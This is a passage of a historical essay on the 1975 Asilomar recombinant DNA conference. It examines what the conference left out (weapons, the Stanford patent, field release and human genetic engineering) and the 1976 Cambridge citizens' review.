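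Biohazards also had a practical advantage over the other subjects, because biologists could study them safely. *Trust in Science* compares this with the old ban on using phones and laptops during take-off. Manufacturers could test on the ground, with no passengers aboard, whether the devices disturbed an aircraft's electronics, and regulators could then relax the rule. Containment similarly let biologists experiment safely and loosen the rules as they learned more. By contrast, no experiment would answer the question of whether parents should choose their children's genes.

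Krimsky replies that the organisers decided what was urgent by looking at their own work. When participants discussed particular experiments at all, he writes, they mostly discussed the ones they wanted to do. They did not consider commercial ventures or other uses and misuses outside universities. The moratorium was urgent for biologists because it had stopped their research, but someone worried about eugenics or germ warfare would have drawn up a different list of urgent problems. On this view, choosing the tractable question was political because it gave priority to the people who needed it answered.

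The claim that the other questions were remote was only partly right. Designing human embryos was far off, but some medical uses were closer. Eli Lilly, a major producer of insulin, sent someone to Asilomar, and human insulin made by recombinant bacteria entered clinical trials in 1980. Martin Cline made his unauthorised attempt to treat patients the same year. Singer wrote in 1978 that it was foolish to try to predict when scientists would accomplish particular things, and therefore premature to develop policy for them. This is an odd argument, because the same uncertainty means there may not be plenty of time to prepare.

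Still, time really was short, and I doubt that any critic could have drafted a four-day agenda that covered everything. That explains why the organisers did not try to settle the other questions at Asilomar, but not why they planned no second meeting to start on them.

### What biologists were qualified to judge

Baltimore told Grace that he and his colleagues were well aware of the ethical problems but, as scientists, felt unqualified to settle them for the rest of civilisation. This is probably the organisers' best argument. Their critics complain that a small, unrepresentative group made public policy, and that complaint would have been far more serious if the same group had voted on which human genes people might alter.

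Berg and Baltimore also believed that the conference reached agreement because it kept to scientific matters. Berg contrasted it with later meetings on embryonic stem cells, where people talked past one another because they disagreed about when life begins, which more data would not have settled. At Asilomar, people who feared E. coli K-12 and people who thought it harmless could at least agree on what evidence would change their minds.

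Alexander Capron had already challenged this division of labour in 1975. According to Distillations, he told the scientists on the last evening that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a social decision. A microbiologist can estimate the chance that a bacterium will survive in someone's gut, but how much risk a laboratory cleaner should have to take, and for what knowledge, is a question of value. Setting a containment level involves both. If biologists lacked the standing to decide questions of value, they also lacked the standing to decide part of what they decided at Asilomar.

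Not all the participants were experts on the hazards, either. Boyer later recalled that most arrived knowing little about microbiology or infectious disease. Krimsky suggests that the organisers could have filled the gaps by asking professional associations to nominate people, issuing an open call for papers on the risks, and approaching organisations concerned with health at work. He thinks they did not because they feared losing control of the issues.

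The experts also had a stake in the answer. Berg wrote in 2008 that he had been struck by how often scientists acknowledged the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call had started the affair, said that he could afford to worry because his own career did not depend on the technique. He thought that if it had, he would probably have found a reason not to worry.

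So the argument from competence gives the organisers a good reason for not ruling on human genetics. It is a much weaker defence of the guest list, because they could have invited people who had the knowledge they knew they lacked.

### The weapons convention

The strongest version of the argument for leaving out weapons starts from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, an agreement between governments that already covered new biological weapons, however they were made. A meeting of biologists could not bind any army, so discussing weapons would have added nothing to the law. It would also have taken time from laboratory safety, where the meeting could make a difference.

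The organisers gave a simpler explanation at the time. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to Fred Iklé of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the convention would prohibit weapons work with recombinant DNA. He explained that participants had not discussed biological warfare because they were more concerned about what current research might do to public health. Like Cobb's archival findings, the letter is evidence that the organisers had not been relying on the convention.

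Berg gave another reason when Grace interviewed him. Scientists suspected that the Russians were working on such weapons and that the Americans might be too, but they felt they had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it. They also did not think they were the ones who should worry about it.

Meselson's success with President Nixon in 1969 suggests that the organisers underrated themselves. Novick's group plainly thought biologists had something to say, and endorsing its call for a treaty would have taken only a sentence or two in the final statement.

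It would be unfair to hold the convention's later failure against the organisers. Fredrickson insists on judging the conference only by what its participants could have known, and they could not have known that the Soviet Union was already breaking the convention.

### Rules that laboratories would obey

In 1974 and 1975 the organisers could ask colleagues to stop or change an experiment but could not force them to, and this shaped their requests from the beginning. Baltimore later explained that the moratorium letter made firm requests about only two types of experiment because the case against those was obvious enough for people to accept without much thought. The case against putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria was vaguer and more convoluted, and a firm request about it would have made the whole letter harder to accept.

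The strategy worked for the moratorium, which Berg and Singer report was universally observed, although many scientists disliked it. The organisers could not count on the same success at Asilomar, where tempers were worse and they expected participants to reject their draft. One of them later said that they had planned to avoid a vote because they thought they would lose it. Participants were already divided over weapons and free inquiry. If the organisers had tied the containment rules to a position on either issue, participants might have rejected the rules too, and laboratories would have gone back to work with whatever precautions each chose.

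Research funding made compliance easier to secure. Baltimore told Grace that NIH provided more than 90 per cent of research funds at the time. Two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its lead. Companies were free to ignore the rules, but Baltimore says that they all complied, and Berg thought they were more careful than the universities. He reasoned that a firm that broke the Guidelines would have faced angry neighbours, and that companies could afford better facilities. Both men were speaking from memory and had a stake in the result, and neither cites inspection records.

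Critics answer that what colleagues will accept depends on what suits them, so a rule that passes this test may be weaker than the danger requires. They can also object to how the consensus was reached. Novick wanted his group's report published in full because he felt the summary in the provisional statement did not do it justice. The organisers refused, and Krimsky says they worried it would look like a minority report. Stanley Cohen, who voted against the statement, remembered an almost religious fervour in which people who disagreed were afraid to speak.

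I find the argument from compliance convincing for the containment rules but much less so for the silence on weapons. University laboratories had to change their habits to meet a containment level, so their cooperation mattered. But most people at the conference could have voted for a call for governments to ban military genetic engineering without having to change anything in their own laboratories.

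### Leaving the rest to others

It counts in the organisers' favour that Baltimore announced the exclusions in the opening session, in front of 16 reporters. If they had dropped weapons and human genetics quietly, the public might have assumed that the scientists had considered these subjects and found nothing to worry about. Naming the excluded subjects made it possible for a legislature, a commission or another conference to take them up. In a 2004 essay, Berg wrote that he and his colleagues had expected people to deal with the other issues as they became "imminent and estimable".

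Krimsky partly agrees, writing that the conference could at best make one contribution to policy, because biohazards were important but not the whole problem. A defender of the limited agenda could accept this. The dispute is over whether anyone made the other contributions, and critics say that no other forum did so in time. When Berg and Singer called for vigorous public debate on these issues in 1995, they could point to the Human Genome Project's programme on ethical, legal and social questions, but it had begun only in 1990.

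The organisers were also less welcoming to other bodies than this argument suggests. Singer wrote in 1976 that she and her colleagues were all trying to stop any interest in legislation, which she thought would be inflexible. The next year Senator Kennedy proposed an 11-member national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to regulate and license laboratories. Berg told Congress that attempts to govern the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and drive young people out of the field. Distillations counts 16 bills in Congress by 1978. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill when scientists opposed it, and Congress passed none of the bills.

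These bills were mainly about laboratory safety, so their defeat does not prove that Berg and Singer wanted to prevent debate about eugenics or weapons. But a standing commission with a lay majority was the most likely place in Washington for that debate to begin, and the people who had left the wider questions to others helped to defeat the commission.

A condition that Berg later attached to the method makes this harder to excuse. In 2008 he wrote that when a new technology raises concerns, scientists from publicly funded institutions should find common cause with the public, as early as possible, about how to regulate it. Once corporate scientists dominate a field, he warned in a passage that Grace quotes, it will "simply be too late". He had seen this change himself. He believed Congress lost interest in restrictions when people saw that there was money in the technique, and he credited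 the founding of Genentech, Boyer's company, and its first sale of shares. The founding, in 1976, may have played a part, but the shares did not go on sale until October 1980, long after Kennedy had given up.

Berg's condition supports the decision to act quickly in 1975, when nearly everyone who could make recombinant DNA worked in a university. It also counts against postponing the question of commerce. If it is too late to regulate a field once companies dominate it, nobody will be able to do much about commercial problems by the time they are imminent.

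### The anniversary verdict

In 2000 Capron reunited many of the leaders of the 1975 meeting. They concluded that it had succeeded because it confined its questions to safety, and that the same method would no longer be enough. Capron recalled the reunion in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), an article carried by the Genetic Literacy Project.

The first half of this is to be expected from people assessing their own work, but it had not always been so easy to say. In March 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted raising the alarm. He replied that it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he faced the choice again. He described the experience to a senator as "nightmarish and disastrous". Watson called the moratorium a silly emotional response. By the anniversary, the feared epidemics had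 failed to appear, biotechnology was a large industry, and the meeting looked much better. Russo wrote at the time, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, that people generally regarded the meeting as a success.

The second half concedes a good deal to the critics. The organisers had argued that experts could settle safety first and leave society to deal with the rest. If the method fails whenever ethical and political questions are inseparable from the technical ones, then it worked in 1975 partly because the organisers could keep them apart. Berg thought that attempts to repeat Asilomar for genetically modified food and stem cells had failed because these questions could not be separated. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace quotes, gave a more mundane explanation in 2003. He said the field had become much larger and more competitive, and commercial pressure had made voluntary agreement harder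 to reach.

### Grace's test of success

Grace wanted to know whether people trying to prepare for advanced AI could learn from Asilomar, so she asked how similar the two efforts were, whether the conference had succeeded, and what other lessons it offered. She found many similarities. In both cases the danger was new, the reasoning about it was speculative, and a serious mistake might be irreversible. But many eminent scientists had worried about recombinant DNA, and their concern was with experiments that people could already do. Baltimore told her that participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

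To judge success, she separated several things that people often confuse. A forecast of danger may be false but reasonable on the evidence available. A precaution may be widely followed but too weak to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. A meeting may also do some good that nobody planned.

Grace concludes that the predicted problems were not real, since recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe as far as accidents go. She leaves open whether a sensible person in 1975 should have worried. Berg said that the scientists on his committee thought there was probably little or no risk, but that none of them could have put it at zero. Scientists still disagree about whether people at the time should have known better. Most of those involved thought the danger worth acting on, so Grace tentatively sides with them.

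She finds that the actions achieved their immediate aims. The moratorium held, the conference produced recommendations, and NIH adopted and then relaxed them. It is less clear that the actions would have prevented a disaster if one had been coming. In her example, an organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. This would halve the problem if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if it destroyed civilisation.

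Some of the precautions were also weaker than they looked. Biologists had disabled *E. coli* by removing a gene it needed to make an essential nutrient, assuming it would starve outside the laboratory. But ordinary *E. coli* in guts and sewers can make the nutrient. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, told Grace that he and others had repeated the old experiments and found that the disabled bacteria survived when they could feed on wild ones that had burst.

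Grace is more confident about the conference's side effects. It taught biochemists to handle microbes more carefully, which was worth doing whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. It also let scientists keep regulating the work themselves. She declines to call this a benefit to society, because that depends on whether scientists or governments should regulate such work.

Grace's tests are sensible and she applies them evenly, but they mostly measure the conference against the dangers it set out to prevent. A meeting could pass them all and still have chosen the wrong danger. She notes that deliberate harm is "a different story" and that the conference did not focus on it. Her list of consequences mentions weapons only as an example of distraction. Baltimore told her that worry about engineered organisms had probably drawn attention away from natural ones, which he thought were still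 more promising as weapons.

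## What became of the questions left out

Baltimore's view that natural organisms still made the more promising weapons fits what researchers have since learned about the Soviet arsenal. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the stockpiles still consisted of unmodified strains fifteen years after Asilomar. But by then Soviet scientists had spent well over a decade trying to improve those strains with the new genetics, so the problem Baltimore had ruled out was real.

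Critics of Asilomar need to show that an excluded question turned out to be serious, that the conference delayed attention to it, and that a wider agenda would have changed what happened. The second claim does not follow from the first, nor the third from the second.

### A weapons programme already under way

The Soviet decision came before the conference. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates it to between 1969 and 1971 and describes a top-secret 1971 edict that gave military biotechnology high priority. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. As Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, the treaty came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar.

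Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, did the most to promote the idea. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics until 1964. Ovchinnikov apparently concluded that only the military would pay to catch up. Former weapons scientists credit him with saying that nobody would fund ten medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure he ever said it. Ovchinnikov reportedly made his case in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, before anyone had joined DNA from two unrelated species. His ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ-warfare programme and wanted to keep it going. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing such weapons.

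The evidence for these motives is weaker than the evidence that the programme existed, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The official papers on the decision remain closed. Much of the account comes from interviews with scientists in the programme's civilian branch, who were not cleared to know how their superiors had made the decision.

Some people at Asilomar did know about the programme. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the affable members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it. South Seattle Emerald's summary of a *Nature* article by Cobb says there were three of them, with international reputations. They hid their links to the weapons work and "played dumb", according to the summary, which suited the common belief that Soviet science was hopelessly behind. Neither account claims that they learned anything at the conference beyond what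 they could have read in journals.

Recombinant DNA gave the programme a new way to pursue old aims. Weapons scientists had long exposed bacteria to radiation or chemicals and picked out the mutants that were hardier or more virulent. With the new methods they could try to insert a chosen gene, for example one that made plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics. Leitenberg observes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 could already be seen in the American programme that President Nixon closed in 1969. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the aircraft sprays and small bombs that would deliver them. These weapons could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska.

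Recombinant DNA thus expanded what the laboratories could attempt and helped justify a system of 40 to 50 facilities, but by 1990 it had not changed the weapons in storage. Zilinskas presumes, however, that the Russian military still keeps engineered strains in its collections, and outsiders have never been able to inspect its laboratories.

The exclusion at Asilomar did little to delay diplomatic attention. When Baltimore talked to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency after the conference, one suggestion was that governments might formally interpret the convention as outlawing recombinant DNA weapons. Cobb reports that this interpretation won support at a United Nations disarmament conference in 1976, and that the countries in the treaty adopted it in 1980. It did much the same thing as the treaty against such weapons that Novick's plasmid group had asked for, but the Soviet programme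 continued.

The convention did not provide for inspection. The original British draft had done so and had also banned research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions before the signing in 1972. A wider conference could have called for them to be restored, but the participants would have had little evidence to cite. According to a book review published by the Arms Control Association, very little was known about the Soviet programme until 1989, when one of its scientists defected to Britain.

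Even then, evidence and political pressure were not enough to get inspectors into the military laboratories. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which President Bush, Margaret Thatcher or their senior officials pressed Moscow to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Yeltsin promised to abolish it but left the officers who ran it in their posts, and talks on access to the laboratories collapsed in 1996. If two governments with a defector's testimony could not secure inspections, a resolution by 150 biologists would hardly have done so in 1975.

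A statement on weapons might more plausibly have influenced biologists in countries where they could openly refuse military work. Cobb notes that the American armed forces were becoming more interested in recombinant DNA. A professional rule against such work might have restrained them, but the United States had already given up its offensive biological weapons programme, so the rule would have been a safeguard in case that policy changed.

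### The patent that nobody announced

The conference had much closer ties to commerce than its programme suggested. In 1973 John Morrow, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it and transcribed it into RNA. The *New York Times* reported in May 1974 that bacteria might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, saw the article and approached Cohen and Berg about the commercial possibilities. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and Cohen hesitated until Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave all the profit to industry.

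Cohen gave Stanford's licensing office a formal description of the invention on 24 June 1974. The moratorium letter, which he and Boyer had signed, came out in July. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic method in November, just before the legal deadline. Within six months, the two men had asked colleagues to hold back from some uses of a technique and had cooperated in claiming it as property.

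Accounts differ slightly on when Berg found out about the patent. Cobb writes that he was horrified to discover it a few weeks before the conference. Yi, in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes Reimers's earlier approach and a letter that Morrow sent Berg on 23 January 1975. Morrow had just learned that Stanford's claims left him out as an inventor, and he was refusing to sign away his rights. He also asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work funded mainly by NIH. The accounts are compatible if Berg knew in 1974 that Stanford was interested in a patent but learned only in January that it had applied for one.

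By 10 February Reimers was reporting to a Stanford administrator on talks with the university's biochemists. They worried about how it looked for Stanford to seek a patent "while at the same time advising the scientific community to 'go slow'". They discussed dropping the application, handing it to an outside body, or going ahead. Berg feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, and he did not mention the application to the conference.

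A few participants knew about the patent anyway. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first experiment with Cohen and Boyer, asked Cohen about it during the meeting and recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it. *Rolling Stone* described a man at Asilomar hiding behind his hat like a newly arrested gangster, and Cohen later admitted it was him.

The organisers' defenders can say that Baltimore openly named the other excluded subjects, but nobody announced that the patent was excluded. An outsider could not have known that Berg's employer, one of the two universities behind the method, hoped to earn money from it.

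On 31 March 1975, about a month after the conference, the patent office accepted most of Stanford's claims to the method in an initial decision. In April 1976 Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech to make medicines with engineered bacteria. When the patent came up at an MIT symposium that June, critics accused Cohen of trying to control DNA research. He answered that Stanford would require licensees to follow the NIH Guidelines. This offer mattered because the Guidelines did not otherwise bind private firms, but Reimers had already conceded in a letter to NIH that the main safeguard against misuse was scientists' restraint, not the patent.

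That restraint failed in at least one laboratory. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), began to clone the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that he believed NIH had approved, but NIH had not yet certified it for use. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for another month before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

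The safety rules also helped decide who won the insulin race. Anyone who wanted to clone the natural human insulin gene needed a P4 laboratory. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard, one of the main competitors, ended up cloning rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain. Boyer did not want to work under P4 conditions, so in February 1977 he arranged for chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build an insulin gene from scratch. NIH had based its containment levels on what natural DNA might contain, such as stray viruses, and a gene assembled from chemicals contained none. In September 1978 the Genentech team inserted its artificial gene into bacteria, and Eli Lilly signed a contract with the company. Arthur Riggs, one of the City of Hope scientists, later said that the controversy had "actually influenced a change in the plan".

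Yi argues that commercial ambition overtook public health as the main concern of leading molecular biologists. By the late 1970s they were complaining less about the hazards of their work than about regulation, patents and secrecy among competitors. In 1980 Congress passed the Bayh–Dole Act, which encouraged universities to patent government-funded research. Stanford received its patent the same year, and the patent brought the two universities and the two inventors about $255 million, according to the South Seattle Emerald.

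Commerce was a real question in February 1975, and the silence about it postponed open argument about the patent by more than a year. An open discussion might have changed who received the royalties. After the criticism in 1976, Cohen told Reimers that he would not object if Stanford gave up the patent, so the university's decision was open to influence. A discussion is much less likely to have stopped the industry, because companies could have used the method without a patent, and Genentech's success also depended on separate patents for artificial genes.

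An open discussion could also have done harm. Cobb thinks that if news of the patent had spread before or during the meeting, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick. Participants who suspected this might have rejected the containment rules, and nobody had any others ready. Berg's silence may have protected the rules, but it also hid a conflict of interest from the people who voted for them.

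### Bacteria for the field

Containment was little help to anyone who wanted to use engineered organisms outdoors. It relied on bacteria that would die if they escaped, but a bacterium made for farmers has to survive in a field. NIH dealt with the problem in 1976 by forbidding deliberate release. Two years later it allowed exceptions, so someone would have to judge them.

The first big dispute was over a plan to protect crops from frost with engineered bacteria. The bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* lives on leaves and makes a protein that helps ice form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for this protein and wanted to spray potato plants with the altered bacteria, hoping they would crowd out the natural ones. NIH approved the trial in 1983. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in May 1984 Judge John Sirica stopped the trial because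 NIH had not properly assessed its effect on the environment. An appeals court upheld his decision on the Berkeley trial the next year.

The courts found that NIH, an agency that specialised in medical research, had approved an agricultural release without adequately considering where the bacteria might spread. In 1986 the White House divided responsibility for such products among several agencies. The case had not shown that the bacteria were dangerous, and no environmental damage followed the trials, which finally took place in California in 1987 after vandals had pulled up some of the plants.

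The argument about delay is quite strong here. According to Briggle, the organisers of Asilomar invited no ecologists. The first Guidelines banned field releases rather than assessing them. If the organisers had asked in 1975 what evidence a release would require, NIH might have had a method for assessing releases by 1983, and Lindow might have avoided some of the four-year wait. This claim is fairly modest and more believable than most claims about what a wider agenda would have achieved, but it assumes that scientists could have agreed on a method. At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, participants spent several hours on how to measure the environmental risks of engineered organisms. Cobb reports that when someone asked whether the Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this, the answer was "No".

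The conflict over genetically modified food had other causes. Monsanto's herbicide-resistant soybeans reached Europe in 1996, mixed with ordinary ones. That March, after years of reassuring the public, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Shoppers had reason to distrust experts who told them that food was safe. Campaigners also objected to the power that patented seeds gave a few companies. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but many Europeans remained opposed.

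Better ecological advice in 1975 would not have prevented the beef scandal or answered objections to corporate control of seed. Discussing ownership might have prepared regulators for those objections, but there is no good evidence that it would have changed what European shoppers were willing to eat.

### Human heredity, from 1982 to 2018

Human genetics had drawn the most attention of the excluded subjects before the conference, and it continued to do so afterward. In 1975, Brandt notes, the *New York Times* linked recombinant DNA to hopes of preventing disease and to fears of "armies of obedient slaves".

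The organisers could have included Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who would have raised the subject. He had taught Janet Mertz about the medical, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. Yi reports that Donald Brown, who led the working group on the DNA of higher organisms, asked Signer about the risks of mixing genes from animals and bacteria. Signer replied that he would like to discuss eugenics and who controlled the direction of research, but he was not invited.

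In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that a living, engineered bacterium could be patented, and leaders of Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations wrote to President Carter that nobody in government was considering the moral questions. In response, a presidential commission on medical ethics published a study, *Splicing Life*, in November 1982, seven years after Asilomar. The commission's executive director was Alexander Capron, the lawyer who had told the scientists at Asilomar that they were not competent to balance risks against benefits.

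The commission distinguished between two kinds of treatment that people had often discussed together. Altering cells in a patient's body affects that patient, much as other medical treatments do. A change to sperm, eggs or an early embryo can pass to descendants who never agreed to it, and the commission thought this needed much more caution. It did not find genetic engineering wrong in itself, but it wanted a standing body to keep the subject under review. Congress created one in 1985, but its members were divided over abortion, and it had stopped operating by 1990.

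The NIH committee that had written the containment rules therefore took on the review of gene therapy. It added a process for treatments that altered a patient's own cells and declined to consider proposals for heritable changes. In 1990, after a slow and public review, NIH doctors began the first approved trial, on a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune disorder. Martin Cline had attempted gene therapy without authorisation ten years earlier.

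Heritable changes became practical after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. Baltimore chaired an international summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to make a baby from an edited embryo until people had resolved the safety problems and reached broad agreement that it was acceptable. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Baltimore called the episode a failure of self-regulation.

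That remark is weak support for what the critics had said about Asilomar, because He Jiankui's decision did not result from a lack of earlier discussion. Scientists and ethicists had discussed heritable changes for half a century, and Chinese rules issued in 2003 already forbade what he did. The conference may have delayed an official American inquiry by a few years, but it did not stop anyone outside it from discussing human genetics. An extra session in 1975 would probably not have restrained a man who ignored much more recent and explicit warnings.

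The critics could answer that a broader meeting would have created a habit of public decision-making, so that scientists would not still have been leading the discussion in 2015. This is possible, but institutions would have had to survive for forty years to sustain that habit, and the one that Congress created lasted about five. Even a broad agenda does not guarantee that people will discuss a difficult subject. About 300 people from six continents, including activists and social scientists, attended the anniversary meeting in 2025, and Cobb records that they did not debate human genetic engineering.

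### The question the organisers kept

During the 1975 conference James Watson heckled that nobody could even measure the risks. Over the next few years biologists measured some of them.

The simplest experiment was to have people drink cultures of K-12. In 1975 two British scientists, Herbert Williams Smith and Ephraim Anderson, each reported in *Nature* that the bacteria generally disappeared from the gut within days. Anderson had been among the fiercest critics of the plasmid group's report, so he was an unlikely source of reassuring results.

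A more ambitious experiment tested the fear that had started the controversy. At NIH, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and causes tumours in newborn rodents. They put its DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, working in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, the former centre of the American biological weapons programme. This was a good test of whether bacteria could turn a tumour virus into a gut infection. The mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some constructs with two copies of the viral DNA did infect mice when injected, but far less efficiently than the virus itself.

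The experiments made the original threat much less plausible, but they did not show that every combination was harmless, and critics pointed to the infections by injection as evidence that a risk remained. The 1977 discovery that the genes of higher organisms contain long interruptions, called introns, also made the threat much less plausible. Bacteria cannot remove introns, so they usually cannot make a working protein from a natural animal gene. Yi cites this as one reason NIH began to relax its rules on the DNA of higher organisms in late 1978.

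From January 1980 a biologist could do most work on monkey DNA in an ordinary laboratory with ordinary K-12, though the same work had needed a P4 laboratory in 1976. In 1981 Baltimore and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. The NIH committee decided to keep them compulsory for NIH-funded researchers but simplified them further in 1982. The feared epidemics did not occur before or after the rules were relaxed.

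The organisers can take credit for rules that changed with the evidence. NIH loosened them within about five years, as the organisers had promised. The absence of epidemics is weak evidence that containment worked, because K-12 would probably not have caused one anyway. Loosening the rules also did not settle whether laboratory research in general is safe. Virologists still disagree bitterly about "gain of function" experiments, in which researchers alter viruses to learn how dangerous they might become. The starting organism in those experiments can already cause disease.

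After 1975, safety questions also went to a dedicated NIH committee that met regularly, could get funding for experiments and could revise its decisions. There was no comparable American body for commerce, field releases or human genetics. When decisions about field releases and human genetics could no longer be put off, they went to the NIH committee, which by then had little left to decide about K-12. It had to acquire expertise in ecology and medical ethics as the cases arrived. Asilomar probably had more influence on who first judged those questions in the United States than on how they were decided.

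## Whether wider participation widened the questions

Many of Asilomar's critics assume that a more varied group would have asked more varied questions. A good test of this assumption came about eighteen months after the conference, when a city council and a board of citizens were examining the same technology and the city had the legal power to ban it.

The city was Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (2025), Leber describes how historians came to treat Asilomar as a case of secrecy and self-interest, and Cambridge as its opposite, a case of openness and public participation. He thinks both reputations are partly myth.

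### The hearings of 1976

In February 1976 Harvard ran a short classified notice in a local newspaper announcing a public meeting about plans to "renovate" rooms for research on animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025). The molecular biologist Mark Ptashne wanted the rooms for a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of physical containment. Several Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald.

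In June a weekly newspaper ran a cover story about the quarrel, and one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries showed it to him. Vellucci knew little about molecular biology, but he had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to ease the city's parking problems. He called a public hearing for 23 June, which turned out to be the day NIH issued its Guidelines. Maxine Singer came to the hearing to explain them.

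The hall was full, and the hearing lasted until about midnight. Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations. He asked whether everyone in the room had *E. coli* inside them, whether anyone could guarantee that there was no risk, and whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town. When a Harvard biochemist tried to reassure him, he recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. He also talked a good deal about Frankenstein, and later told an interviewer that he had done so on purpose because reporters were never satisfied without it.

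Most of these questions were about safety, though they differed from the ones biologists had asked at Asilomar. Vellucci asked about sewers and crowded streets. Science for the People, the radical group that had sent the open letter to Asilomar, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a day-care centre.

Two speakers went further and asked who should decide. Vellucci asked the scientists whether they had "enough foresight and wisdom to decide which direction the future of mankind should take". Jonathan King of Science for the People attacked the choice of NIH, which both funded and regulated the research, as "like having the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco safety". Leber's description of the film that Charles Weiner and his students made of the hearing does not mention weapons, patents or human heredity. However, the film lasts only half an hour, so somebody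 may have raised those subjects during the rest of the evening.

In *Current Opinion* (1976), the Boston group of Science for the People called for a halt to all work that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally, including work in industry and biological warfare research as well as universities. The group also complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

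After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for something much more limited, a "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work, and Leber in one place gives its length as six months. But Science for the People wrote at the time that it lasted three months and did not cover the less restricted experiments. The group is probably right about the scope, since its main complaint was that those experiments could continue. The council also set up a review board.

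### Nine citizens and their charge

Nine people joined the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board in August. They included a nurse, a social worker, a nun, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote *Genetic Alchemy*. None was a working research scientist, though several worked in public health.

The city asked the board to examine the "hazards of experimentation to the citizens of Cambridge", especially possible "adverse effects on public health". The council had the clearest authority to act if it treated recombinant DNA as a health matter, because Massachusetts cities had broad powers to remove or prevent causes of sickness but no comparable powers over the army or the patent office.

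The members met for five months and cross-examined experts for and against the research. They thought of themselves as a citizens' court, and Scheffler writes that they wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the work was safe for the city. They cannot have applied this standard literally. *One city's concern*, a newspaper report of February 1977, says they recommended that the research go ahead under extra rules, although they had concluded that neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known.

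The board acknowledged that it was confined to health hazards. In its report it called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". Baltimore had said something similar about weapons when he opened the Asilomar conference. So the best-known attempt to give citizens a say in recombinant DNA left out much the same subjects as the scientists had.

The membership did affect how the board worked. The board wrote that people outside "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should help weigh risks against benefits. It also said that, because of who its members were, nobody had worried during the deliberations about institutions losing funds or researchers leaving town. At Asilomar, by contrast, most voters had careers in the field.

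Leber doubts that the citizens had much power. Cambridge already used citizens' committees, Harvard was close to approving the laboratory before the hearings began, and much of the debate continued the university's own quarrel before a larger audience. Harvard and MIT also brought in famous scientists to argue their side, and Watson and Berg wrote to the mayor. Drawing on a 1979 study by Rae Goodell, who with Weiner had interviewed many of the participants, Leber adds that the board lacked the technical knowledge to estimate the risks. This is a fair point about the risk estimates, but it matters less for the rules the board proposed, many of which concerned things a nurse or a social worker would understand.

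### What the city added to the Guidelines

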